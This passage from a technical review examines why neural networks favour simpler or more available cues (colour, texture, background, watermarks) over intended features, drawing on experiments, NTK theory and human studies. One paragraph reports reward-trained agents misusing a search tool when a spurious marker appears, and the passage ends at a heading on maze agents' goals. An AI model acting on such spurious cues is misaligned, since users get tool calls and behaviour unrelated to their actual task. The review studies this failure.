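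where K̃(*f*) is an approximation to the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. If *a* is 1, a function that takes 10 more bits to describe has an upper limit 1,024 times lower. The bound comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, who derived it for systems that turn inputs into outputs in general.

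Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it on a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The network has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew random weights many millions of times and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions were simple, as measured by how far a compression method could shorten each function's list of outputs.

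Trained networks do not have random weights, so the argument also assumes that training selects roughly evenly among the weights that fit the data perfectly. In the small network, the functions that training found most often were also the most likely under an approximation to random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this promising evidence but say the question needs much more work.

### How far complexity explains the preference

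The bound requires a length in bits. Multiplying the parameter counts by the number of bits per parameter gives one, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) lists this product among several measures of description length. At 32 bits per parameter, colour needs 38,400 bits and scale needs 147,200. With *a* equal to 1, the upper limit on the scale rule's probability would then be 2¹⁰⁸⁸⁰⁰ times lower than the limit for the colour rule. If the real probabilities differed by anything like this factor, networks would hardly ever use scale when colour was available, yet ResNet20 made some use of it. The counts may rank the cues correctly, but they don't measure how strongly networks prefer one cue to another.

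They also measure what training can find, and a smaller network might be able to recognise orientation with weights that training never reached. A standard ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, and a network of this size may struggle to learn orientation perfectly even without a competing cue. In that case, the network could favour another cue because it learns orientation imperfectly, whatever the volume of the orientation solutions.

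All the counts come from one architecture. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it can recognise a triangle anywhere in the picture without learning each position separately. A feed-forward network doesn't share weights this way and might need many more parameters for shape, but it had the same order of preferences as ResNet20 once colour was removed. This supports the view that the order depends mainly on the cues, although Scimeca and colleagues did not measure complexity in the other two architectures.

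The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far less probable than the bound allows come from simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have a limited total probability, but a particular simple rule could be among them.

The bound also applies to one function at a time, whereas many functions count as following colour, agreeing on most pictures but differing on a few unusual ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, point out that the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ. If each has probability 2⁻ᴷ, there are about a thousand times as many functions at complexity 30 as at complexity 20, but each is about a thousand times less likely, so the two groups are equally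 likely. Knowing that the simplest colour rule is common therefore doesn't establish how much of parameter space colour-following networks occupy in total.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the simplicity bias by drawing the initial weights of networks with the tanh activation function from a wider range. The trained networks tended to learn functions more complex than the target, and they generalised worse on simple targets. In the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), they conclude that networks generalise well when the bias exactly offsets the growth in the number of possible functions as complexity increases.

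Changing the activation function can also change which cue a network learns to use. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests this with collages that join a handwritten digit and a more complex photograph. Networks with the common ReLU activation relied mostly on the digit, while specially learned activation functions shifted this reliance towards either part. A cue's complexity therefore depends partly on the network, even if cues rank similarly across the usual architectures.

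### Complexity and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, replace parameter counts with a measure of how quickly a network learns a cue. They train a network on progressively more examples and record the number of bits it needs to encode the next label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. A cue's complexity is the number of bits beyond what the fully trained network would need, summed over all the labels. If the excess is 1 bit for the first label, 0.5 for the second, 0.2 for the third and nothing after that, the complexity is 1.7 bits.

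They predict that a network will use the cue with the lowest total cost,

complexity + *N* × (bits per label that the cue leaves unexplained),

where *N* is the number of training examples. Suppose a colour rule has a complexity of 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per label unexplained, while a digit rule has a complexity of 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. Colour is cheaper up to 900 / 0.3 = 3,000 examples, and the digit is cheaper beyond that.

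Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in coloured handwritten images. They varied how reliable colour was, and in other experiments added small watermarks that predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. The dataset sizes at which networks changed cue had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The theory covers only rules that use one cue each, but the networks changed gradually and used both cues around the switch.

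This is stronger evidence than the ranking of four cues, because the theory predicts both which cue is simpler and when the preference will change. For a fully confounded training set, it predicts no change, because each cue alone explains all the labels.

A few exceptions can reverse the result. In DiagViB-6, ResNet18's accuracy for shape on conflict pictures rose from 0% to 98% when hue disagreed with shape in 5% of the training pictures. If those exceptions are split evenly between the other two classes, a hue rule leaves about 0.34 bits per label unexplained, or roughly 14,700 bits over the 43,740 training pictures. By Marty and colleagues' measure, a shape rule could be that much more complex than a hue rule and still give a shorter total description.

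## Making one feature larger or easier to extract

Colour and shape differ in many ways. To find out which difference makes a network prefer one to the other, an experimenter can change one property of a feature, such as its size in the picture, and check whether the preference changes. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) did this with shapes, textures and colours. Their networks preferred features that covered more pixels and varied less from picture to picture, whatever the type of feature.

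### Pixel count and noise

Wolff and Wolff drew ten features on a black background: three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus sign), three textures, and circles in four colours. Each class was a pair of features shown in the same picture, such as a plus sign and a yellow circle. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine training sets of five classes, with every feature in exactly one class of each set. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set and tested each network on all 45 pairs. If the plus sign belongs to class 1 and the blue circle to class 2, a picture with both is a conflict stimulus.

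A feature's score is how often the network assigned pictures containing it to its class. Each feature appears in nine pairs, one of which is its own training class, so a feature that lost every conflict would still score about 11%.

To test the effect of size, Wolff and Wolff made one shape, one texture and one colour large, another of each small, and the rest medium. The networks preferred the large features most and the small ones least. When the large and small features swapped sizes, the preferences reversed. Only the sizes had changed, so the first result was not due to which particular shape, texture and colour had been large. Wolff and Wolff conclude that networks have no general preference among colour, shape and texture once size and noise are equal.

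This doesn't contradict the strong preference for colour in DSprites, where colour and shape were properties of a single object and covered the same pixels. Each of Wolff and Wolff's features was a separate object. Their result is good evidence that a network can learn to use a large object rather than a small one, but weaker evidence about which property of one object it will use.

They also kept the blue circle's size constant and made it a noisier cue in three ways. Randomly varying its hue lowered the preference for it. Shifting its hue towards green lowered the preference for both the blue and the green circle. Leaving it out of some pictures of its class had a similar effect. They describe this omission as a loss of predictivity, but it is a milder change than making a feature indicate the wrong class, which an absent circle doesn't do.

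Wolff and Wolff summarise their findings as "signal minus noise", where signal is the pixel count and noise combines deviation, overlap and predictivity. The terms have no common unit and no weights, so the formula can't predict which feature a network will use if one is larger and the other more consistent.

Consistency can matter much more than size. In an earlier experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, each picture of a handwritten digit had one extra pixel whose position indicated the class. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test pictures, accuracy dropped from 100% to 13%, barely above chance, because the network had learned to use the pixel instead of the digit.

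Wolff and Wolff reproduced this failure and then made the training digits more alike by keeping only those closest to their class average, as measured by another network's activations. As the training digits became more uniform, accuracy on ordinary test digits without the pixel rose, and accuracy on the pixel alone fell. This suggests that the network had relied on the pixel because it never varied. But selecting typical digits also left fewer different digits to learn, so the experiment changed the amount of variety as well as the distance from the average.

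Marty and colleagues varied how hard a feature was to learn without changing its size. Their watermark always occupied a single column of pixels at the edge of the picture, but they changed the number of patterns it could show. When there were more patterns to learn, networks needed more training data before they switched from relying on the digit to relying on the watermark.

### Changing only the test pictures

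The size of a cue can affect a network's answers even after training has ended. Wolff and Wolff altered the conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, in which texture covers the background as well as the object, and showed them to a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. The last two columns are calculated from their figures for shape bias and for the share of pictures in which the network's answer matched either cue.

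| Test pictures | Shape bias (against texture) | Answer matches shape | Answer matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

Wolff and Wolff expected shrinking an object to favour shape, because halving its width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area. In the last row, shape bias rose only because texture recognition fell by a larger proportion than shape recognition.

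Geirhos and colleagues had still found a texture bias when they cut textures into plain silhouettes. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the edge of a cat's leg against its body. Style transfer preserves these contours, but silhouettes lack them.

Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background texture in six steps and found that shape bias rose in every model they tested. In their matching test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 went from choosing shape in 2% of trials to choosing it slightly more often than texture. Vision transformers rose to choosing shape in 70% to 80% of trials.

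These tests didn't change the network's weights, so they measure how conspicuous a cue is in the test picture, not how available it was during training. Wolff and Wolff's experiments with ten features used the altered features in both training and test pictures, so they can't separate the two influences.

### A generator with adjustable availability

Hermann and colleagues built a data generator that sets predictivity and availability independently. For each example, it chooses a label *y*, either −1 or +1, and draws a number *z*₁ for the potential shortcut and *z*₂ for the core feature. Both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their means are *y*μ₁ and *y*μ₂ respectively. The sign of each number indicates the label, and a larger μ makes the sign more reliable. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

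The network doesn't receive *z*₁ and *z*₂ directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = α₁*z*₁**w**₁ + α₂*z*₂**w**₂,

where **w**₁ and **w**₂ are random directions of length 1. The factors α₁ and α₂ are the features' *amplification*. If α₁/α₂ is 64, a change of 1 in the shortcut moves the input 64 times as far as the same change in the core feature. Predictivity stays the same, because multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign.

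The generator can also make a feature less available by *nesting* it, which means passing it through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The input still contains the information, but the trained network has to undo more layers to recover it.

These training sets are only partly confounded. Hermann and colleagues gave the two features a correlation of 0.6 within each label, so when both have a predictivity of 0.9, they predict different labels in about 12% of examples. Each feature is right in half of those examples, so neither is the better predictor.

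To see what a trained network relies on, they test it on 900 combinations of *z*₁ and *z*₂, spaced evenly on a 30 × 30 grid, and calculate

reliance = (2/*n*) × (|Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₁)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₂)|),

where *n* is the number of combinations and *ŷ* is the network's answer, written as 1 or 0. A network that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of +1, one that uses only the core feature has −1, and one that uses both equally has 0.

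Even the optimal classifier makes some use of a less predictive feature. When the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut a weight of about 0.27 and the core feature about 0.66, and its reliance is about −0.67. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

A network can have a positive shortcut bias and still rely more on the core feature. In the example above, a bias of 0.5 corresponds to a reliance of about −0.17, so the network uses the shortcut more than is optimal but does not prefer it. When both features have a predictivity of 0.9, the optimal reliance is 0, so any positive bias is a preference for the shortcut.

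### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues first trained eight-layer fully connected networks on 3,200 examples. The networks relied more on the amplified feature when both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and, with enough amplification, even when the amplified feature was less predictive. The pattern also appeared when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6. Each result is an average over 10 runs, so it doesn't show whether some individual networks relied more on the other feature.

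Whether amplifying a feature makes it more available depends on the network, even when the data are the same. With the shortcut amplified 64 times and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. Linear networks, which have no activation function between their layers, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. A theoretical analysis in the same paper also shows a bias in ReLU networks but not in linear ones.

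Nesting had a similar effect. When the features had equal amplification, networks preferred the one behind fewer random layers. This result comes from only 3 runs per setting.

Because amplification by a factor of 64 is extreme, Hermann and colleagues also tested a more modest change in pictures. They drew a circle and a square whose colours represented *z*₁ and *z*₂, and placed them at random without overlap. The basic size was 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, and the circle could be up to five times as large. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied on it too much even when it was less predictive than the square.

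This isolates the effect of size better than comparing texture with shape does, because both features are colours and differ mainly in the area they cover. It also suggests one reason networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

### Birds, backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues then looked for the same effect in more natural pictures, using the *Waterbirds* dataset, which combines photographs of water birds and land birds with photographs of water and land. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify the bird, kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted, changing much more than an optimal classifier's accuracy would have.

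The researchers found a similar pattern in *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity photographs, when they trained networks to predict the label "attractive" and smiling was the other feature. They conclude that the background and the smile must be more available than the features the networks were supposed to use, because predictivity alone doesn't explain the networks' behaviour.

This conclusion depends on the optimal classifier being given the type of bird, whereas a network has to learn to recognise birds from about 1,200 pictures. If a network can identify birds with only 80% accuracy, a background that predicts the label 90% of the time is more useful to it. Difficulty of recognition is part of what availability means, but inferring availability from the network's errors comes close to the circular reasoning that the generator avoids.

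Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure a feature's availability more independently, by how closely it matches the patterns the network should learn fastest according to its neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of the network. In real image datasets, they found that shortcuts such as the background were less predictive but more available than the intended features.

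Hermann and colleagues also edited the Waterbirds pictures by enlarging the bird, or by removing parts of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise to it. They did at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Networks classified more of the conflicting pictures by the bird when the background was smaller or less clear. The background changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, even though only its final layer was trained on the new task.

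Which feature a network uses depends on the training pictures as well as the test pictures. Hermann and colleagues compared two networks on the same test pictures, one trained with birds at 40% size and the other with birds at 80%. Maps of which pixels influenced each answer highlighted mostly the background for the first network and the bird for the second. But enlarging the bird both hides part of the background and shows the bird in more detail, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference.

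### Raising predictivity to 100%

Most of Hermann and colleagues' training sets contained examples that contradicted the shortcut. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) also tested training data with no such examples. They blended a texture into each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 categories, so that the texture always matched the object's category. They trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the activations of six pretrained networks, and tested them on images with mismatched textures.

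| Strength of the texture | Answer matches object | Answer matches texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 79% |
| 0.35 | 11% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 90% |

Object and texture were equally predictive in all four rows, so a change in availability must have caused the increase in texture answers. A stronger texture also hides more of the object, which probably explains part of the effect. Even when textures were nearly random in training, the classifiers recognised 70% of objects at a texture strength of 0.15 but 52% at 0.50.

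Whether texture predicted the right answer affected the classifiers' choices more than picture quality did. When Park and colleagues degraded the pictures but kept texture fully predictive, the classifiers still chose the texture in 77% of conflict pictures and the object in only 6%.

Park and colleagues also varied predictivity during training. In one experiment, a small convolutional network had to name one of four shapes, each filled with one of four textures. After normal training, it chose the right shape in 5.6% of conflict pictures and the texture's class in 87.9%. When training began with random textures, it chose them in 81.2% and 10.2%. The two networks were almost equally accurate on pictures in which the cues agreed (89.4% and 87.7%).

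This benefit did not last on CIFAR-10. Networks trained from scratch with nearly random textures classified 30.5% of conflict pictures by the object and 6.8% by the texture. After one pass through data with highly predictive textures, they classified 4.7% by the object and 82.7% by the texture, and after 48 passes they classified all of them by the texture.

The difference may be due to how well the networks had learned the first feature. The CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified most objects, so using texture could greatly reduce their error. A network that already recognises shapes accurately has less to gain from a new cue. An experiment with textured digits fits this explanation. When texture had previously been a poor predictor, a network that used attention still chose the right digit in 95.4% of conflict pictures after one pass through the texture-biased data. A small convolutional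 network did so in only 63.3%. Park and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, and longer training might have reduced both figures.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied how often a coloured border matched the category of a CIFAR-10 picture. The border was 4 pixels wide and covered 44% of the 32 × 32 pixel picture. They trained small convolutional networks for 200 passes through the data, then tested them without borders.

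| How often the border matches the category | Accuracy without the border |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

When Truong and Truong removed the border, the networks trained with a perfectly reliable one scored 10.2%, which is about chance for 10 categories, so they had apparently learned nothing useful about the objects. Networks trained with a border that was wrong in 5% of pictures scored 58.5%. In DiagViB-6, exceptions in 5% of the training pictures were also enough to make a network learn shape. Truong and Truong's test removes the border instead of setting it against the object, so it doesn't measure cue preference.

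Truong and Truong attribute the results to *weight decay*, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They propose that a rule based on the border needs larger weights than one based on the object, so weight decay slowly pushes the network toward the object rule. In a fully confounded set, this could in principle make a network stop using the border even though using it never causes an error. But this didn't happen at the one strength of weight decay for which they tabulate this case.

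The other evidence for this explanation is weak. Stronger weight decay did not help networks learn the objects. When the border was right 95% of the time, accuracy was 58% to 69% with the weakest weight decay, 55% to 58% with intermediate values, and 26% to 44% with strong values. The theory predicted that doubling the weight decay would halve the time before a network switched to the object, but the experiments didn't show this. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the hardest combination of bird and background stayed between 7% and 9% regardless of the weight decay. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the shortcut needs larger or smaller weights.

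The method used to rescale activations inside the network also had a large effect. With a 95% reliable border, a ResNet-18 reached 78.1% accuracy on borderless pictures with batch normalisation and 50.5% with group normalisation, two standard methods. Each was run with only one seed, so some of the difference could be chance, but the four seeds of the smaller network had a standard deviation of just 2.3 percentage points.

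Agents that learn from reward can also respond strongly to how reliable a cue is. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned when to use a search tool, and some of the prompts contained a superficial marker. When at least 80% of the training examples with the marker were paired with the search tool, the agents often searched on mathematics problems that included the marker. At 70% or less, they largely stopped doing so. This suggests a threshold rather than a steady increase, but the result comes from one marker, and other cues may have different thresholds.

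### People and networks learning the same task

People also tend to learn a simple rule before a more accurate one, and the order of examples affects whether they go on to learn the second. In Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, 207 people learned to sort eight drawings of bugs into two categories. The bugs varied in wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features gave the right category for only six of the eight. Each participant had a matching neural network that received the same 240 examples in the same order.

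| Strategy in the final test | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and exceptions, evenly mixed training | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Rule only, evenly mixed training | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Rule and exceptions, exceptions mostly early | 19.4% | 29.2% |
| Rule only, exceptions mostly early | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Early exceptions did not protect either group from relying on the simple rule later, much as early training with random textures did not protect the CIFAR-10 networks. People and networks behaved similarly partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match human accuracy.

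People can also miss a cue that is easy to see and highly predictive. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge the direction of moving dots. Colour was irrelevant at first but later predicted the answer. Only some participants used it, even though the noisy motion was often hard to judge.

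*Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* reports results from a similar task, in which participants had been responding by position and colour came to predict the same response. By the last blocks before anyone mentioned colour, 7 of 22 children and 7 of 21 young adults were using it significantly more often than chance. The group averages of 58.0% and 63.7% colour-based answers therefore combine a minority who had found the cue with a majority who showed no clear sign of using it.

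These participants had first learned to solve the task another way, which may have stopped them from looking for a new cue. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and convolutional networks to categorise the same unfamiliar objects, using shape and other features that predicted the category. People mostly used shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when those were more predictive. When several features predicted the category, people tended to learn only one. The networks preferred features other than shape, and relied on those features more when they were more predictive. They did so even when the researchers started with a network already biased towards shape and froze its convolutional layers.

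A feature's availability therefore depends on both the learner and the picture. The people in this experiment had spent their lives recognising objects by shape, and they saw far fewer examples than a network sees in training. Either difference could explain why they ignored features that the networks easily learned to use.

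## What theory predicts about the easier feature

Researchers have proposed several theories of why networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features. Most predict that a network will follow the feature that creates the larger difference between the two classes' inputs. These theories rely on strong simplifications, and most describe the typical result of training rather than how individual runs differ.

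### A very wide network as a similarity function

When training corrects a network's output for one input, it also changes the output for others. A correction for one red circle will usually change the output for another red circle more than the output for a blue square. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures this effect for any two inputs *x* and *x*′:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′),

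where ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change with each weight.

In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays constant, and the random differences between initial weights average out. Training then works like regression with the kernel as a fixed similarity function. The network's output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs.

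Such a network learns some patterns faster than others. An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the network learns at a single rate, set by a number called its *eigenvalue*. According to Lim and colleagues, after training on squared error for time *t* at learning rate η, a fraction e^(−ηλ*t*) of the error remains along a pattern with eigenvalue λ. When η*t* is 0.3, 5% of the error remains for an eigenvalue of 10, and 74% for an eigenvalue of 1. A feature is therefore highly available if it matches patterns with large eigenvalues.

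### The sign rule

Hermann and colleagues applied this theory to their data generator, in which μ sets a feature's predictivity and amplification sets its availability, written here as *a*. They proved that, by their measure, availability does not bias linear networks but does bias networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The direction of the bias in ReLU networks is

sign[(*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)].

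A value of +1 means a bias towards the more available feature, and −1 means a bias towards the less available one. If feature 1 is more available, the second bracket is positive, so the bias is towards feature 1 whenever *a*₁μ₁ is larger than *a*₂μ₂.

Suppose *a*₁ = 2, *a*₂ = 1 and μ₁ = 1, which gives feature 1 a predictivity of 0.84.

| μ₂ | Predictivity of feature 2 | *a*₁²μ₁² | *a*₂²μ₂² | Sign |
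|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 4 | 2.25 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 4 | 6.25 | −1 |

The network relies more on the more available feature when the other feature has a predictivity of 0.93, but less when the other has a predictivity of 0.99. When the two features are equally predictive, the network favors the more available one, and it relies on both equally only if they are also equally available.

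### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks with two layers. It replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler quadratic function, which gives a similarity of 0.27 instead of 0.32 for two perpendicular inputs of length 1. The proof also assumes that examples of the same class are almost identical. Hermann and colleagues checked the last two approximations by running regressions on 50 examples with the exact ReLU kernel and a little variation within each class, and the bias followed the predicted pattern.

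However, the rule assumes almost no variation within each class, which limits its use for studying predictivity. A μ of 1 gives a predictivity of 0.84 only if the feature's values have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the check, the standard deviation was 0.01 and the smallest μ was 0.1, so even the weakest feature was almost perfectly predictive. The training set was effectively confounded, and *a*μ measured only how far apart the two classes were along each feature. The rule therefore applies more directly to confounded training sets than to a trade-off between availability and predictivity.

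The measure of bias is also indirect. Hermann and colleagues rescale one feature in the formula for the network's predictions and calculate how closely the new predictions align with the old ones. For ReLU networks, the first eight derivatives of this alignment are the same for both features, so the sign rule comes from the ninth. The rule gives the direction of a bias but not how often a network would follow each feature on conflict stimuli.

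For linear networks, the rescaling multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the alignment doesn't change and the measured bias is zero. A linear network can still rely more on one feature than the other. Suppose two features always agree and have availabilities of 2 and 1, so the training inputs are (2, 1) for one class and (−2, −1) for the other, with labels of +1 and −1. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, each update is proportional to the input, so the weights stay in a 2 to 1 ratio. They end at 0.4 and 0.2, where the output matches the label (0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1). On the conflict stimulus (2, −1), the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network follows the more available feature. Availability determines the 4 to 1 ratio between the two contributions, much as salience determines each cue's share in the Rescorla–Wagner model.

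Under the proof's assumptions, the approximate ReLU kernel also gives 0.6 for this stimulus. One of its two eigenfunctions matches the linear network's, and the other has the same value for both classes, so it can't help separate them.

Yet linear networks showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, probably because the features varied and sometimes disagreed, which let the data determine the best weight for each. If the experimenter doubles a feature's size, a linear network can compensate by halving its weight. In a confounded set, where the features always agree, many combinations of weights fit the data equally well, and gradient descent leads to one that gives the larger feature more influence.

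### Shortcuts that most examples share

Lim and colleagues show that linear networks can also favour a shortcut because it gives the right label in most examples. They model the training data as large clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label and small clusters in which it doesn't. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for a cluster is

π*m*² + *v*,

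where π is the cluster's share of the examples, *m* the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* the average variance within clusters. After training, the network's weight for the cluster's direction has a size of π*m* / (π*m*² + *v*).

Suppose *m* is 1 and *v* is 0.1. A cluster with 95% of the examples has an eigenvalue of 1.05, and one with 5% has an eigenvalue of 0.15, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction seven times as fast. The final weights on the two directions are 0.90 and 0.33. If *v* is 0.001, the final weights are 0.999 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears by the end of training. Because real data vary considerably within clusters, Lim and colleagues call the small-variance assumption in earlier work "somewhat risky".

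The theory assumes that a few examples contradict the shortcut, so it doesn't cover two features that are exactly equally predictive. If the training set contains only red circles and blue squares, there are no small clusters, and the leading eigenfunction combines colour and shape according to how much each changes the input, as in the linear example above. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Lim and colleagues found that a corner patch became more available, by their kernel measure, as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

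### A linear shortcut before XOR

A fixed kernel cannot describe how a network develops new features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoid this limitation by analysing a two-layer ReLU network of finite width in which both layers learn. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each either −1 or +1. The XOR of the first two numbers always gives the right label. The third is a shortcut that gives the right label in all but a small share ε of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

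They prove that the network almost certainly learns to classify by the shortcut. As *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with XOR and 0% where they conflict. This happens even when the network trains for about as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The network initially learns the shortcut faster because it correlates with the label on its own. Neither of the first two numbers does, so a unit has to combine them before they become useful. The initial push towards XOR is therefore weaker by a factor of roughly √*d*, or 10 when *d* is 100. Later, the shortcut hinders the learning of XOR by removing most of the training error. This resembles *gradient starvation*, which *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes as a stronger feature reducing the network's response to another.

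The proof requires ε to be positive but to shrink towards zero as *d* grows, so it covers near-ties. The result should also hold for an exact tie, since that removes the only examples that favour XOR over the shortcut.

When exceptions are more common, XOR can catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long this takes for a single idealised unit that already relies on the shortcut. Its response to XOR grows exponentially at the rate

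*R* = 2ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The table shows results for an initial XOR strength of 0.01. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Examples that contradict the shortcut | Growth rate *R* | Time until XOR catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.395 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

The growth rate falls to zero as exceptions disappear, so without any exceptions XOR never catches up. This may help explain why Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned a hard feature when the easy one was wrong in only 1% of examples. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of whole networks, XOR overtook the shortcut when exceptions were common enough, but some units still responded to the shortcut.

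### The feature with more variance

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* includes a theorem that limits how far the kernel's leading directions can differ from the directions in which the training data vary most. A feature that accounts for much of the variance should therefore be among the first that a network learns. In the paper's coloured digits, colour accounts for about 25% of the variance, and whether the digit is below 5 accounts for 16.61%. The sign rule depends on a similar quantity, *a*²μ², which is the variance between the two classes along a feature.

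The theorem doesn't use labels, so it also applies when two features are equally predictive. However, it guarantees little when the inputs are similar to one another. For 1,000 pictures of length 1 with similarities of up to 0.5, it is informative only if the leading eigenvalues of the data exceed the rest by more than about 120, which is a large gap given that all the eigenvalues add up to 1,000.

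The variance shares are also harder to calculate for a confounded set. The paper groups the pictures first by colour and then by digit, and measures how far apart the group averages are. If the set contains only red circles and blue squares, grouping by colour gives the same groups as grouping by shape, so both features get the same share. As with decodability, comparing the features requires pictures in which colour and shape vary independently.

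The paper uses game theory to model later training. It treats each training example as a player that can strengthen either a part of the network for the correct feature or a part for the shortcut. Under the paper's assumptions, training on all the examples at once leads to the shortcut, while training on small random batches leads to the correct feature. In an experiment on coloured digits, test accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with the full set. The test pictures had the same correlation between colour and digit as the training pictures, so this small difference is weak evidence about which feature each network used.

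This part of the theory assumes that the shortcut cannot classify every training example, so the network has to memorise noise to fit the exceptions. It therefore doesn't cover an exact tie, because a confounded set has no exceptions and nothing in the data makes one feature correct and the other a shortcut. Random batches don't always prevent shortcut learning, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also uses them, though it requires large ones.

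### One prediction for all seeds

At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every seed. Lim and colleagues' formula also assumes that the network's output is zero before training, which removes the other effect of the initial weights. The kernel theory therefore predicts a single solution for each combination of data, architecture and training method. If two features are equally predictive and equally available, the sign rule gives zero. This could mean that every network uses both features equally, or that half the networks follow one feature and half follow the other.

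The linear example shows how such a split can arise. Suppose both features have an availability of 1, so the training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. After training, the weights add up to 1. If the first weight started 0.1 higher than the second, they end at 0.55 and 0.45. The output for the conflict stimulus (1, −1) is then 0.1, so the network follows feature 1. If the second weight started higher, the network follows feature 2. Across seeds, half of the networks therefore always follow feature 1 and the other half always follow feature 2.

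A difference in availability makes the seed less important. If feature 1 is twice as available as feature 2, training contributes 0.6 to the output for the conflict stimulus (2, −1), so the network follows feature 2 only if the initial weights contribute less than −0.6. If the initial weights are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens for about a quarter of seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it happens for about one seed in 2,500.

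LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does apply to individual nonlinear networks of finite width. It holds with high probability over the initial weights and random batches, so networks trained from nearly all seeds should learn the shortcut. But the theorem compares a linear feature with XOR, which is much harder to learn. For features that are closer in availability, such as two colours, none of these theories predicts what share of ordinary networks will use each one.

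## Colour against shape as the goal of maze-solving agents

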